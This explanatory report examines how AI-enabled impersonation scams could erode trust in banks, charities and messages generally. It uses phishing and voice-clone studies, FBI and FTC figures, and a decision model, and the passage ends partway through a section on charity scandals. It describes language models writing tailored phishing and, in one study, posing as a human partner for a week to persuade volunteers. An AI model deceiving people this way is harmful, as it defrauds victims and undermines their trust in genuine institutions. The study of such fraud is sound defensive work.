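# How AI-enabled fraud might erode trust in legitimate institutions

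## AI impersonation scams and the kinds of trust they could damage

An impersonation scam is a fraud in which the criminal poses as a real organisation or person, usually a bank, tax office, police force, delivery firm, charity or relative in trouble. Such scams are much older than computers, and for most of their history they had giveaways such as odd spelling, a stranger's voice or a story vague enough to fit anybody. Generative AI, which produces text, speech, pictures and video on request, removes many of these signs. The scams directly harm the people who lose money. They may also harm the organisations being impersonated, and everyone who depends on hearing from those organisations, if people who have met enough convincing fakes stop believing genuine messages.

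In an everyday case, a criminal clones a bank adviser's voice from a recording and calls a woman who has dealt with the adviser for years. Her phone displays the bank's name, and the voice tells her that a thief is emptying her account and that she must move her savings somewhere safe at once. The adviser knows nothing about the call. Scammers fake family emergencies in the same way. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) begins with a scammer posing as a grandchild who has been in a car accident and needs money. It also reports a November 2026 warning from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer-protection agency, about cloned voices.

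Suppose a woman realizes that a call from her bank's security team is an AI impersonation and hangs up. She has lost no money, and official statistics won't include the call unless she reports it. A month later the bank's real security team calls about a real theft, and she hangs up on them too. How often people reject real calls like this, how far their suspicion spreads and how much harm it does are separate questions, and the answers depend on which kind of trust they have lost.

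### Three kinds of trust

Message trust is the belief that a message really comes from the organisation it names. Researchers measure it by showing people a mix of genuine and fake messages and counting how many of each they accept. They need both counts because a person who rejects everything will catch every fake but also miss genuine messages from her bank. Outside the laboratory, an organisation can track whether customers open its emails and return its calls.

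Institutional trust is confidence that an organisation, or a kind of organisation, will act honestly and competently. Surveys measure it by asking people how much confidence they have in banks, charities or the tax office. Deposits and donations are an indirect and noisy measure, since people may stop donating for other reasons, such as losing a job.

Generalized trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. The standard survey question asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. Psychologists also use longer questionnaires, and experimental economists give volunteers money and measure how much they entrust to a stranger.

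These beliefs can change independently. The woman in the example might think her bank is honest, keep all her savings there, and still refuse every call from someone claiming to represent it. Her neighbour might think the same bank is dishonest but never doubt that its letters are genuine. A claim that AI fraud "destroys trust" is therefore hard to test until someone specifies which of the three beliefs it refers to, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

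### What AI changes: cost, scale and fit

Phishing, the cheapest form of impersonation, uses a message to trick the recipient into opening a harmful link or handing over a password. Spear phishing tailors the message by mentioning the recipient's name, job or colleagues. Tailoring used to take a person's time, so criminals reserved it for people with access to large sums and sent everyone else a template.

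*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing messages written by a large language model, a program that generates fluent text. The model wrote individual messages to 7,700 people, starting with only their email addresses. According to the security company Phishing Tackle, the personalised messages nearly tripled the click rate of generic ones and cost roughly three US cents each. At that price, a criminal could write individually to a million people for about $30,000. This nearly removes the expense that once limited tailored fraud to a few rich targets, although the criminal still has to turn a click into a theft and then move the money.

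People can no longer rely much on poor writing to spot a scam either. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing messages on 101 participants in four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for messages written by human experts, 54% for fully automated messages, and 56% for automated messages with some human help. With about 25 people in each group, one person's click shifts a rate by four points, so the study cannot show that the software and the experts were exactly equal, but their lead over the control group is too large to be explained by the small sample. The study used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the team's summary, *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*. Both models date from 2024, and current models write better.

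Adding personal detail to a scam message helps the criminal only if the detail is correct. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge simulated phishing emails at four levels of detail. The first level mentioned only the workplace, and the fourth added a named coworker and a shared project. The odds of a participant choosing "open the link" rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the first to the fourth. Ratings of how convincing the emails were rose much less, by 2.4 points per level on a 100-point scale. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Participants knew that every message was simulated and only stated what they would do, so the percentages do not show how people would respond to real emails. A smaller finding was that, among people who would not have clicked, more personal detail went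 with more deleting and less reporting, which matters to institutions because they cannot warn customers about fakes that nobody reports.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry archive. Across the 35 AI-written emails, suspicion fell as the credibility of the supposed sender rose (a rank correlation of −0.44, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The institutions people trust most are therefore the most useful to impersonate, which is why criminals use their names.

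Language models can also keep up a conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, a fraud in which a supposed friend or lover wins someone's confidence over weeks and then steers them to a fake investment site. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. The researchers told them that both partners were people. One was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was a language model set up to text like a person. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Volunteers complied with 46% of the AI partner's requests and 18% of the human's. They also rated the AI partner higher on trust questionnaires.

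The percentages represent about ten and about four of the 22 volunteers. Each volunteer met both partners, so the strength of the result depends on how many said yes to both. Depending on that overlap, an exact test gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, so chance could plausibly explain the gap. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool from the AI and a puzzle game from the human, and some people have more use for one than the other. The humans were also new to the work, whereas a real operator has months of practice. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites the experiment as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human scammers, but the sample is too small to support that claim. The safer conclusion is that a 2025 model could pass for a person for a week and get a fair number of people to do as it asked. The model posed as a private individual, so the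 experiment did not test how discovering such a fraud affects anyone's trust in a bank.

The same team interviewed insiders from Southeast Asian scam compounds, where criminal syndicates hold thousands of workers, many of them trafficked. All 34 people they interviewed from late 2024 onwards described using AI daily. Workers used it to polish their tone, translate into languages they did not speak and draft replies, and some syndicates used face-swapping software for short video calls. The scams were not yet fully automated. Insiders said that trafficked labour still cost less than the models, and syndicates kept the last stage, taking the money, for their most experienced people.

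### Cloned voices and faked faces

Voice is more convincing than text. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified AI voices only about 60% of the time, not far above guessing.

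*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), the newest and largest test, gives a lower figure for the first of these tasks. It collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who heard two recordings and said whether one person had made both. The speakers were 100 public figures. When a real recording was paired with a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same" 59% of the time, and so rejected the clone 41% of the time. But people are poor at matching voices in general. Listeners answered "same" only 69% of the time for two real recordings of one speaker, and 26% of the time for two different speakers. The rate for clones was about three quarters of the way from the rate for different speakers to the rate for the same speaker.

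Listeners did not recognise the speaker in nearly four fifths of those trials, but familiarity with a voice may not help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, many with accuracy between 60% and 80%. In one of them, participants correctly recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. The method used to make the fakes can shift average accuracy by as much as 20 points, which explains part of the spread and suggests that older figures overstate how well listeners would do today.

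A scammer posing as a bank seldom needs to copy a particular person's voice, since most customers don't know who works in the call centre. The voice only has to sound like a competent human. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners each heard 16 recordings of scam calls, some by people and some by AI, and classified 37.5% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With so few listeners and clips, the below-chance score probably reflects those particular recordings. But listeners made errors in both directions, and mistaking a human voice for AI is the error that would hurt a real bank employee calling a customer.

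Advice to listen more carefully has not worked well so far. Participants in that experiment who had received phishing training got an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong, compared with 10 for the whole group. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief practice changed listeners' brain responses but not their answers. Longer training might do better.

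Video fakes are rarer in the record, and one case dominates. In early 2024 an employee of an engineering firm in Hong Kong joined a video conference with fakes of senior colleagues, assembled from pre-recorded material, and then authorised a series of transfers. Ashraf puts the loss at about HK$200 million, or US$25.6 million. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) gives HK$25 million, or US$3.2 million, but it cites a CNN headline that gives $25 million, so it appears to have confused the currencies. The paper also reports that older wire frauds took two or three days of emails, while some fakes of executives have triggered a transfer within half an hour. That speed leaves victims less time to call someone and check.

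### What the official figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. It is the source of the figure of more than 22,000 complaints that Huffman repeated in December 2026. They accounted for 2.2% of all complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people in the United States report online crime, and 4.3% of all losses. People aged 60 or over reported about two fifths of the AI-related losses. No earlier edition had counted AI-related losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

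The breakdown by crime type, in the FBI figures below, shows how little of this is impersonation of institutions as victims describe it.

| Crime type, 2025 | Complaints | Mentioning AI | Losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20.9bn | $893m |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8.6bn | $632m |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3.0bn | $30m |
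| Tech or customer support | 47,794 | 574 | $2.1bn | $19m |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | $798m | $7m |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | $216m | $10m |
| Charity | 662 | 19 | $7.9m | $0.5m |

Investment fraud accounts for 70% of the losses in AI-related fraud complaints. Less than 1% of government impersonation complaints mention AI, and those that do account for less than 1% of that category's losses.

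These counts could be too high or too low. The FBI classifies a complaint as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence. This includes people who only suspected AI was used, and presumably people who invested in fake AI companies, but misses victims who never realised AI was involved. The FBI says the gap between the $632 million and the $8.6 billion lost to all investment fraud shows that there are many such victims. The gap alone does not show this, because fraud without AI would also produce it. Gressel's interviews are better evidence for the FBI's view. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI traces largely to organised crime in Southeast Asia, cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and every recent insider interviewed from those compounds described using AI daily. If AI-translated chat messages count, AI played a part in far more than $632 million of losses. The complaints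 cannot show how much of that money criminals would have taken without AI.

The AI-related rows in the tables also sum to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, well short of the stated totals, even though the FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type. The tables include no explanation for the gap. The total of 22,364 complaints is best read as an order of magnitude.

The FTC (2026) has the better data series on impersonation scams overall, though it does not separate out those that use AI. People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, and these scams made up nearly one in three fraud reports. Between 2024 and 2025, losses to government impersonators rose from $789 million to about $920 million, and losses to business impersonators rose from $866 million to nearly $1 billion, with fake banks taking the most. Imposter scams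 have topped the FTC's list of reported frauds since 2020, before language models and voice cloning were cheap and good, so they were already a large problem when scammers began using these tools. The FTC's and FBI's figures cannot be added together because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's complaint centre.

Most victims tell neither agency. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's written testimony to Congress, cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. Adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimates that fraud of all kinds may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about sixteen times the reported losses of a little over $12 billion. Because so few victims report fraud, the true total is very uncertain.

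The agencies' statistics are also incomplete for studying trust, because they count losses and complaints, and a person can grow suspicious without losing money or filing a complaint. The woman who hung up on the false adviser has learned to doubt her bank's calls, and people like her surely outnumber those who paid. Neither agency's statistics include the figure that would matter for message trust, the share of all calls and messages in a bank's name that are fake.

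### Fake charity appeals

Charities depend on unsolicited appeals more than banks do, but there is little evidence about how criminals use AI to fake those appeals. The FBI defines charity fraud as deception that gets money from people who believe they are donating to legitimate charities, including appeals that follow a disaster. In 2025 it received 662 such complaints, with losses of $7.9 million. Nineteen of them mentioned AI, with losses of $531,455, an average of about $28,000 each, compared with about $12,000 across all charity complaints. The FBI's figures are totals, so they don't show whether the criminals used a cloned voice, an invented photograph of a disaster or just well-written emails.

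The count of nineteen complaints is almost certainly too low. A shopper knows something has gone wrong when a parcel never arrives, but a donor expects at most a thank-you, which a criminal can send. Someone who gives $40 to a false earthquake appeal may never find out, and if she does, she may not think the loss worth reporting to the FBI. The average loss is in the thousands, which suggests that the complaints come mainly from people who lost a great deal. Still, the low count cannot support a claim that AI charity fraud is already common. A charity that wants to know whether criminals are using its name will learn more from its own donors than from the national figures.

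### Scandal and impersonation

A charity scandal and a charity impersonation can look much alike to a donor, because in both she gave money in the charity's name and somebody else spent it. In a scandal, the charity's own officers stole, lied or covered something up, so a donor who trusts it less afterwards has learned something true about it. When criminals impersonate a charity, the charity is also a victim, and the fraud is no evidence about whether its staff are honest or its programmes work. The fraud is evidence about messages bearing the charity's name, so a donor who reasoned with perfect care would lower her message trust and leave her institutional trust unchanged.

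People have several reasons to blame the institution that was impersonated, and some of them are sensible. The institution may share the blame if it let customer records leak, or if it often calls people from unknown numbers and asks for their security details, so that its real calls resemble the fraud. When a fake mentions the right colleague and project, people may suspect that an insider supplied the details, even if the criminal found them on a public website. A bank that refuses to refund a victim gives her a separate reason to resent it. Other people will misunderstand what happened. A donor who hears that her money never reached the earthquake zone may conclude that the charity kept it and never learn otherwise.

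If a donor admires a charity as much as ever but deletes every email that carries its name in case it is a scam, the charity loses her gifts while its reputation stays intact. A survey of confidence in charities would not show this loss.

There is much more evidence on scandals than on impersonation, but it applies to impersonation only by analogy. It probably overstates the loss of trust in institutions, because in a scandal someone inside the organisation is to blame. It also doesn't capture any loss of trust in messages, because a scandal gives nobody a reason to doubt that a charity's letters come from the charity.

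## How people judge whether a message is genuine

A person who gets a call claiming to be from her bank can rarely prove on the spot who is calling. She has to decide whether to do what the caller asks based on what seems right or wrong about the call. In a simple model of that decision, better fakes can make a sensible person stop answering real messages, even if criminals send no more fakes than before.

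### The chance that a convincing message is genuine

The model starts from three quantities. Among messages that claim to come from an institution, the base rate of fakes, b, is the share that are fake. The pass rate of genuine messages, h, is the share of genuine messages that pass the recipient's inspection, and the miss rate, m, is the share of fakes that pass it. Inspection means whatever the recipient does before deciding, such as reading the sender's address or considering whether the story makes sense.

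Suppose 1,000 messages arrive in a bank's name and b = 0.10, so 900 are genuine and 100 are fake. If h = 0.95, then 855 genuine messages pass and she wrongly discards the other 45, which are false alarms. If m = 0.10, ten fakes pass as well. Of the 865 messages that pass, 855 are genuine, or 98.8%. The general formula, an application of Bayes' rule, is:

probability that a passing message is genuine = (1 − b)h / ((1 − b)h + bm)

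Whether a 98.8% chance that a message is genuine is high enough for the recipient to act on it depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the message is genuine, B her benefit from acting on a genuine message, and L her loss from acting on a fake. Acting brings her pB − (1 − p)L on average, and ignoring the message brings her nothing, so she should act only if p exceeds L/(L + B). If L is twenty times B, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.952, so she should act at 0.988.

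If the fakes improve until 90 of the 100 pass, and nothing else changes, they pass alongside the same 855 genuine messages, and the probability that a passing message is genuine falls to 0.905. That is below the threshold, so she is better off ignoring every message sent in the bank's name. In this example, the probability reaches the threshold when about 43% of fakes pass.

If she starts ignoring the bank, she loses nothing to fraud, but she no longer acts on 855 genuine messages. Inspecting messages also barely helps her now. With fakes this good, even a message that fails her inspection is genuine 82% of the time, because most of the messages that look odd to her are clumsily written ones from the bank.

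The ratio of 20 is only an illustration, and it varies a great deal between kinds of message. A genuine text about a parcel might save the recipient a trip, while a fake one could empty her account. If L = 100B, the threshold is 0.990, and she should ignore such texts even when only 10% of fakes pass. A donor who is asked for $40 and would value a genuine gift at $80 stands to gain or lose $40, so the threshold is 0.5. Giving then makes sense even if 90% of fakes pass, provided the fake takes only the $40 and not her card details. Under this model, people will first stop responding to routine messages that are worth little to them.

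Acting on a bank's call about a real theft can save a customer as much as acting on a fake one would cost her, in which case she gains on average only if the chance that the call is genuine is above about 50%. But real calls about theft are rare, so the share of such calls that are fake may be far above 10%. If half are fake and 90% of the fakes pass as genuine, a convincing call is genuine only 51% of the time.

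*Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (Winokur, Treiman and colleagues, 2026) gives more realistic values for h and m. The researchers used a language model to write matched pairs of workplace emails for an invented company, one legitimate and one phishing, on the same subject and in a similar tone, and then edited them by hand. After a short training module on the signs of phishing, participants accepted 88.8% of the legitimate emails and 25.3% of the phishing ones. At those rates, if one message in ten is fake, an accepted message is genuine 96.9% of the time. Acting on an accepted message is still worthwhile when L = 20B, and would remain so until about 15% of messages were fake.

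### What a check is worth

So far the recipient can only act on the message or ignore it. She can also check it, for example by hanging up and calling the number on the back of her bank card. Suppose a check takes time and trouble worth c to her and always gives the right answer. She gains B if the message is genuine and loses nothing to fraud if it is fake, so checking is worth pB − c on average.

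How much a check is worth to her depends on what she would do without it. With m = 0.10 she would act on the message, so a check saves her the expected loss from the occasional fake, about 0.23B. With m = 0.90 she would ignore the message, so a check lets her gain nearly the whole benefit of the genuine ones, about 0.90B. Checking becomes about four times as valuable as fakes improve.

The table gives her net gain from 1,000 messages, 100 of them fake, with h = 0.95 and L = 20B.

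| | 10% of fakes pass | 90% of fakes pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that pass inspection | 10 | 90 |
| Chance that a passing message is genuine | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| Gain from acting on every passing message | 655B | −945B |
| Gain from ignoring every message | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from checking every passing message, at c = 0.1B | 768.5B | 760.5B |

Without checking, she loses 655B when the fakes improve, which is everything she used to gain from the bank's messages. With checking at a cost of a tenth of B, she loses 8B. The damage that convincing fakes do to trust in messages therefore depends heavily on how cheap and reliable checking is, perhaps more than on how good the fakes are.

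*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a similar rule for physicians, with two threshold probabilities of disease. Physicians should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the higher one, and test in between. For messages, checking is best when p lies between c/B and 1 − c/L. At c = 0.5B and L = 20B, that range is 0.5 to 0.975, so the recipient would act on a passing message without checking it when 10% of fakes pass, and check it when 90% do. With L = 20B, checking is never worthwhile once c exceeds 0.952B.

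The medical version also takes into account that tests can be unreliable or risky, and a bank's customer should do the same with her checks. If she checks a fraudulent message by calling the number it gives, she reaches the scammer. The reliability of her check depends on having a way to contact the bank that doesn't come from the message.

Criminals try to keep c high. Ashraf describes how they invent deadlines and demand secrecy so that victims have no time or excuse to verify anything. He argues that in the Hong Kong video-conference fraud, interrupting a confidential meeting of apparent superiors to confirm their identities would have seemed unprofessional. Such embarrassment counts toward c, as does the time spent checking. Institutions also raise c if they keep callers on hold or staff their phone lines with people who cannot see whether a colleague has just called the customer. Technical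 remedies, such as signed records of a message's origin or public lists of who may use a name, can be understood as attempts to lower b, m or c.

### Discrimination and response bias

The model has treated h and m as fixed, but both change with how suspicious a recipient chooses to be. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, describes this choice. In this theory, each message has a suspicion score, which reflects how suspicious it seems to her. Fakes score higher on average, but the scores of fake and genuine messages overlap. She chooses a cutoff and rejects every message that scores above it. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of fake and genuine messages, measured in standard deviations. Response bias is her general leaning towards believing or doubting, expressed in her choice of cutoff.

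If a recipient lowers the level of suspicion at which she rejects a message, she accepts fewer fakes but also fewer genuine messages. She can accept fewer fakes without rejecting more genuine messages only by getting better at telling them apart.

A warning can make people's cutoff for accepting messages stricter without improving their ability to tell genuine messages from fakes. Winokur's participants accepted 89% of genuine emails and 25% of fakes, which gives a d′ of about 1.9 if scores are bell-shaped with equal spread. If a warning led them to accept only 10% of fakes and d′ stayed the same, they would accept only 73% of genuine emails. The warning would look successful in an evaluation that tested them only on fakes. When L = 20B, the stricter cutoff is better for them if more than about 5% of their messages are fake, and worse if fewer are.

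Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a person leans towards trusting messages or rejecting them. In *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (2014), Lynn and Barrett show that a person with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 scores about 80% whether she leans half a standard deviation towards saying yes or the same distance towards saying no. When the question is whether a message is genuine, the first lean leads her to accept many fakes and the second to reject many real messages.

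The theory also says where the cutoff should be. Kaivanto (2014), in *The Effect of Decentralized Behavioral Decision Making on System-Level Risk*, applies the standard result to emails. The recipient should compare how common a message's features are among fakes with how common they are among genuine messages, and reject the message if that ratio is at least

((1 − b)/b) × (cost of refusing a genuine message / cost of accepting a fake)

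In the worked example, this is 9 × 1/20, or 0.45. Falling for a fake is so expensive that she should reject a message even if its features are twice as common among genuine messages as among fakes.

The quality of the fakes does not affect that ratio, but it determines how many messages pass the cutoff. When h = 0.95 and m = 0.10, d′ is about 2.9, and the best cutoff lets through 88% of genuine messages and 4% of fakes. When m = 0.90, d′ is about 0.36, and the best cutoff lets through only 2% of genuine messages. The earlier conclusion that she should ignore nearly everything therefore holds even if she can choose how strict to be.

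Lynn and Barrett conclude that people who are worse at telling two kinds of signal apart should have a more extreme bias toward one answer, even if the base rate and the stakes stay the same. They compare this to people slowing down in a cluttered room when the light is poor, although the room contains no more obstacles than before. In their data, two groups, of 67 and 75 people, earned points for judging whether faces showed anger. Those who were worse at telling the faces apart showed more extreme bias, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.48 in size, and those whose bias was closer to the optimum earned more. The correlations are modest, so people seem to adjust in the right direction but unevenly.

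A customer who has started refusing her bank's calls may have correctly noticed that she can no longer tell real calls from fake ones. If so, urging her to be more trusting would be bad advice.

Advice about suspicious messages conflicts partly because different mistakes harm different organisations. *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* (Canfield and Fischhoff, 2018) simulated phishing attacks on groups of users and estimated the costs and benefits of different remedies. Making users more cautious had a greater net benefit than making them better at telling phishing from legitimate email. This makes sense for an organisation trying to keep intruders out of its network, but a bank or charity whose genuine messages are mistaken for fraud has more to gain from helping people tell the two apart, or from making messages easier to check.

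### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is a well-known economic source for the idea that fraud can drive out honest trade. In its used-car example, owners know whether their cars are bad ("lemons") but buyers cannot tell, so all cars sell at one price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them.

In Akerlof's simplest example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only cars of quality up to 1 are for sale. Their average quality is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though each is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and "the loss incurred from driving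 legitimate business out of existence."

Part of this applies to messages. A recipient who cannot tell genuine messages from fake ones must treat all messages that pass their checks alike, so each convincing fake lowers the value of every genuine message. Criminals bear none of that loss. The largest loss may come from transactions that never happen, as with the 855 unanswered messages in the worked example.

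The comparison with Akerlof's market is weaker for the spiral in which a falling price drives out the good cars, lowering the average quality and pushing the price down again. Messages have no price, though a falling response rate can have a partly similar effect. A charity that gets few replies may stop sending emails, which would raise the share of fakes among the rest. But a bank will keep sending fraud alerts, because they cost almost nothing to send and it has strong reasons to send them. Scammers also earn less when people stop responding, but personalised emails are now so cheap that scammers can survive on very few replies.

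More importantly, only the seller knows whether a used car is a lemon, and he has a reason to lie, whereas a bank knows whether it made a particular call and wants to answer honestly. A car buyer has no such third party to ask, so checking can help much more with messages than with used cars.

However, impersonation undermines one of the remedies Akerlof lists. Guarantees, brand names and licences all help buyers cope with uncertain quality, and a brand works partly because a disappointed customer can punish its owner by buying elsewhere. When a criminal uses the brand, the customer punishes the owner for the criminal's actions. Guarantees are less vulnerable to this problem. A bank that promises to refund victims lowers L, and with it the threshold for responding to the bank's messages, though the bank bears the cost.

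Akerlof also describes trade that survives because people know each other. In rural India, moneylenders charged 15%, 25% or 50% while city banks charged their best customers 6% to 10%. An outsider who borrowed at the city rate to lend in the villages would have attracted the worst borrowers and lost money because, unlike the moneylender, he didn't know who would repay.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) offers a rare real-world test of what happens when software makes it easy to produce a signal that once took effort. In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a large online market for short-term work, gave some of its paying members a tool that wrote a cover letter tailored to any job in one click. Employers could not see who had used it. The study covers more than five million applications over eight months. Before the tool was introduced, a letter that closely matched the job post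 predicted a callback from the employer. Afterwards that correlation fell by 52%. Workers used the tool for only 16.8% of letters, but a close match became a weaker predictor of callbacks even for letters written without it.

The study found no change in overall hiring or wages, but employers relied more on workers' past records on the site, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. The drop in the value of letters was measured by comparing the periods before and after the tool's launch, and GPT-4 came out a month earlier, so it may account for some of the change. The analogy with fraud is also loose, because an employer misled by a polished letter still deals with a real worker and loses far less than the victim of a fake bank. Still, the case suggests that when one sign of quality stops working, people look for another that is harder to fake. On Freelancer.com, that probably favoured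 established workers over newcomers.

### Where people depart from the model

The model assumes that the recipient knows the base rate of fakes, but nobody publishes it and her own experience misleads her. In the worked example with m = 0.10, she rejects 135 of every thousand messages as fake, including false alarms. With m = 0.90 she rejects only 55, because most fakes now get past her. If she judges the danger by how many fakes she notices, she will feel safer as the danger grows, until she loses money or hears about somebody who did. Alarming stories have the opposite effect, because she hears about losses but not about how many genuine messages arrived in the same period.

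People do respond to the base rates they experience, so h and m shift with b. Lynn and Barrett cite evidence that people adjust to base rates more easily than to differences in the stakes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites laboratory searches in which untrained observers missed 40% or more of the targets when these appeared in at most 10% of trials. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews research on airport baggage that attributes much of this to a changed cutoff. When targets are rare, people become less ready to report one, so their correct detections and false alarms both fall. In the face-matching experiments of *You shall not pass*, participants who checked for fake IDs made more errors on whichever kind was rarer, the matches or the mismatches. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*,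 examined the effect in an email task and considered how an attacker might induce it deliberately.

Some of this is sensible, since the best cutoff depends on b. This means that as fakes become more common, people will wrongly reject more genuine messages, even if they are no worse at telling the two apart. It also means that laboratory tests with many fakes probably make participants more suspicious than they are at home. About half the emails in Winokur's dataset were phishing, so in an ordinary inbox people would probably miss more than 25% of fakes and wrongly reject fewer than 11% of real emails.

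A second assumption is that people weigh gains and losses in proportion to their size. Kaivanto replaces it with prospect theory, a model of how people choose between risky options, in which a loss twenty times as large feels only about fourteen times as bad. In the worked example, this alone lowers the threshold for acting from 0.952 to about 0.933. The tendency to feel losses more than gains cancels out, because Kaivanto treats a missed genuine message as a loss too. His full model predicts that people accept too many malicious emails. He also discusses security researcher Ryan West's argument that people would rather gamble on escaping an attack than accept a small, certain loss now. If West is right, people will check less often than the model recommends.

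Most of the time, people don't calculate how likely a message is to be genuine. *Many phish in the 𝒞* (Embrey and Kaivanto, 2022) proposes that a person has several ways of deciding, and that her traits and the situation affect which one she uses. She might deliberate carefully, weigh the risks in the distorted way prospect theory describes, click out of routine without thinking, or click impulsively under strong emotion. Office workers routinely open whatever their bosses and colleagues send, and most organisations would work much more slowly if they didn't. Scammers choose which of these responses to provoke, using urgency to prevent deliberation or a familiar name to trigger routine clicking.

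All the automatic modes on that list lead people to click. A habit of refusing, such as never answering unknown numbers, would also be automatic, and it matters more for institutions. Under the model, a recipient will go back to answering if fakes become easier to spot. But someone who refuses out of habit doesn't inspect the messages, so she can't notice the improvement. Habitual distrust could therefore outlast its cause, though this is a conjecture.

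How people respond to a message can also differ from how they judge it. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016) found that participants performed differently when evaluating emails than when choosing how to respond to them. Values of h and m from a sorting task are therefore only a rough guide to what people will open, answer or delete.

People seldom judge a message by its content alone. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023) stresses the context of a communication, defined as who is communicating, why, where, when and how. In the model, context sets the base rate of fraud, b, before anyone inspects the message. b is close to zero when a customer dials the number on her card, but may be very high when an unknown number calls her about her account. A single b for "messages from the bank" hides these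 differences, and a customer could sensibly stop taking the bank's calls while still opening messages inside its app.

Knowing the sender is the strongest context most people have for judging a message, and fraudsters can exploit it. In an experiment that Kaivanto cites, people were 4.5 times as likely to click a malicious link when the email was faked to look like it came from someone they knew. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), a fake email posing as a known sender fooled 88% of participants, while one that asked for card details fooled 30%. People who know each other, such as family members, can protect themselves by agreeing on a secret word, which Jain and colleagues call a relational password. A charity writing to a stranger for the first time has no shared secret, and a recipient who now trusts only senders she knows will delete its appeal unread.

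## What charity scandals did to giving across the sector

Donation records are the best guide so far to whether a scandal at one charity reduces giving to innocent ones. They show when donors stop giving after a scandal, whereas donors who delete a charity's emails leave few traces. Negative trust spillovers and substitution have opposite effects on other charities' income. A trust spillover is a change in trust in one organisation caused by the conduct of another, or by someone posing as another. A negative spillover would reduce gifts to charities that did nothing wrong. Substitution means moving money from a distrusted organisation to another one, so that total giving falls less or not at all. Donation totals show only the net result of the two.

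Some of the figures only compare giving before and after a scandal, so they also include the effects of anything else that changed in between. A few studies do better by comparing places or charities already affected by a scandal with others not yet affected. The kind of wrongdoing also matters. Several of the best-studied scandals involve sexual abuse or harassment, which reflect very badly on an organisation but give donors no direct evidence about how it used their money.

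### A false Red Cross manager in China

In June 2011 Guo Meimei, a 20-year-old woman, posted photographs of her handbags and sports car on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and falsely called herself a general manager of the Red Cross Society of China, the country's largest charity. Users shared the posts about 100,000 times within a day, and many suspected that she was living on donations. The Red Cross denied any connection the next day and reported her to the police within a week, saying that it was a victim too (Cheng 2016, *Social Media Keep Buzzing!*).

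Of the recorded scandals, this one comes closest to impersonation, because Guo used a name she had no right to. However, she was boasting and did not ask for money. The outcry also exposed real faults in the Red Cross. Provincial branches had charged learner drivers for "rescue training" that did not exist, and a branch in Wuhan had reportedly rented out land meant for storing relief goods. In December the Red Cross repeated that it had nothing to do with Guo but admitted that it had managed and supervised its commercial arm badly. Donors who gave less were reacting partly to Guo's false claim and partly to these real faults, and the donation figures don't show how much each contributed.

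Chinese charities received 6.26 billion yuan from March to May 2011 and 0.84 billion (about $130 million) from June to August, a fall of 86.6%. Li (2011), in *Scandal spate deprives charities of donations*, took these numbers from the China Charity and Donation Information Center, which compiles national statistics. Over the same months, gifts made directly to people in need rose from 39 million yuan to 127 million.

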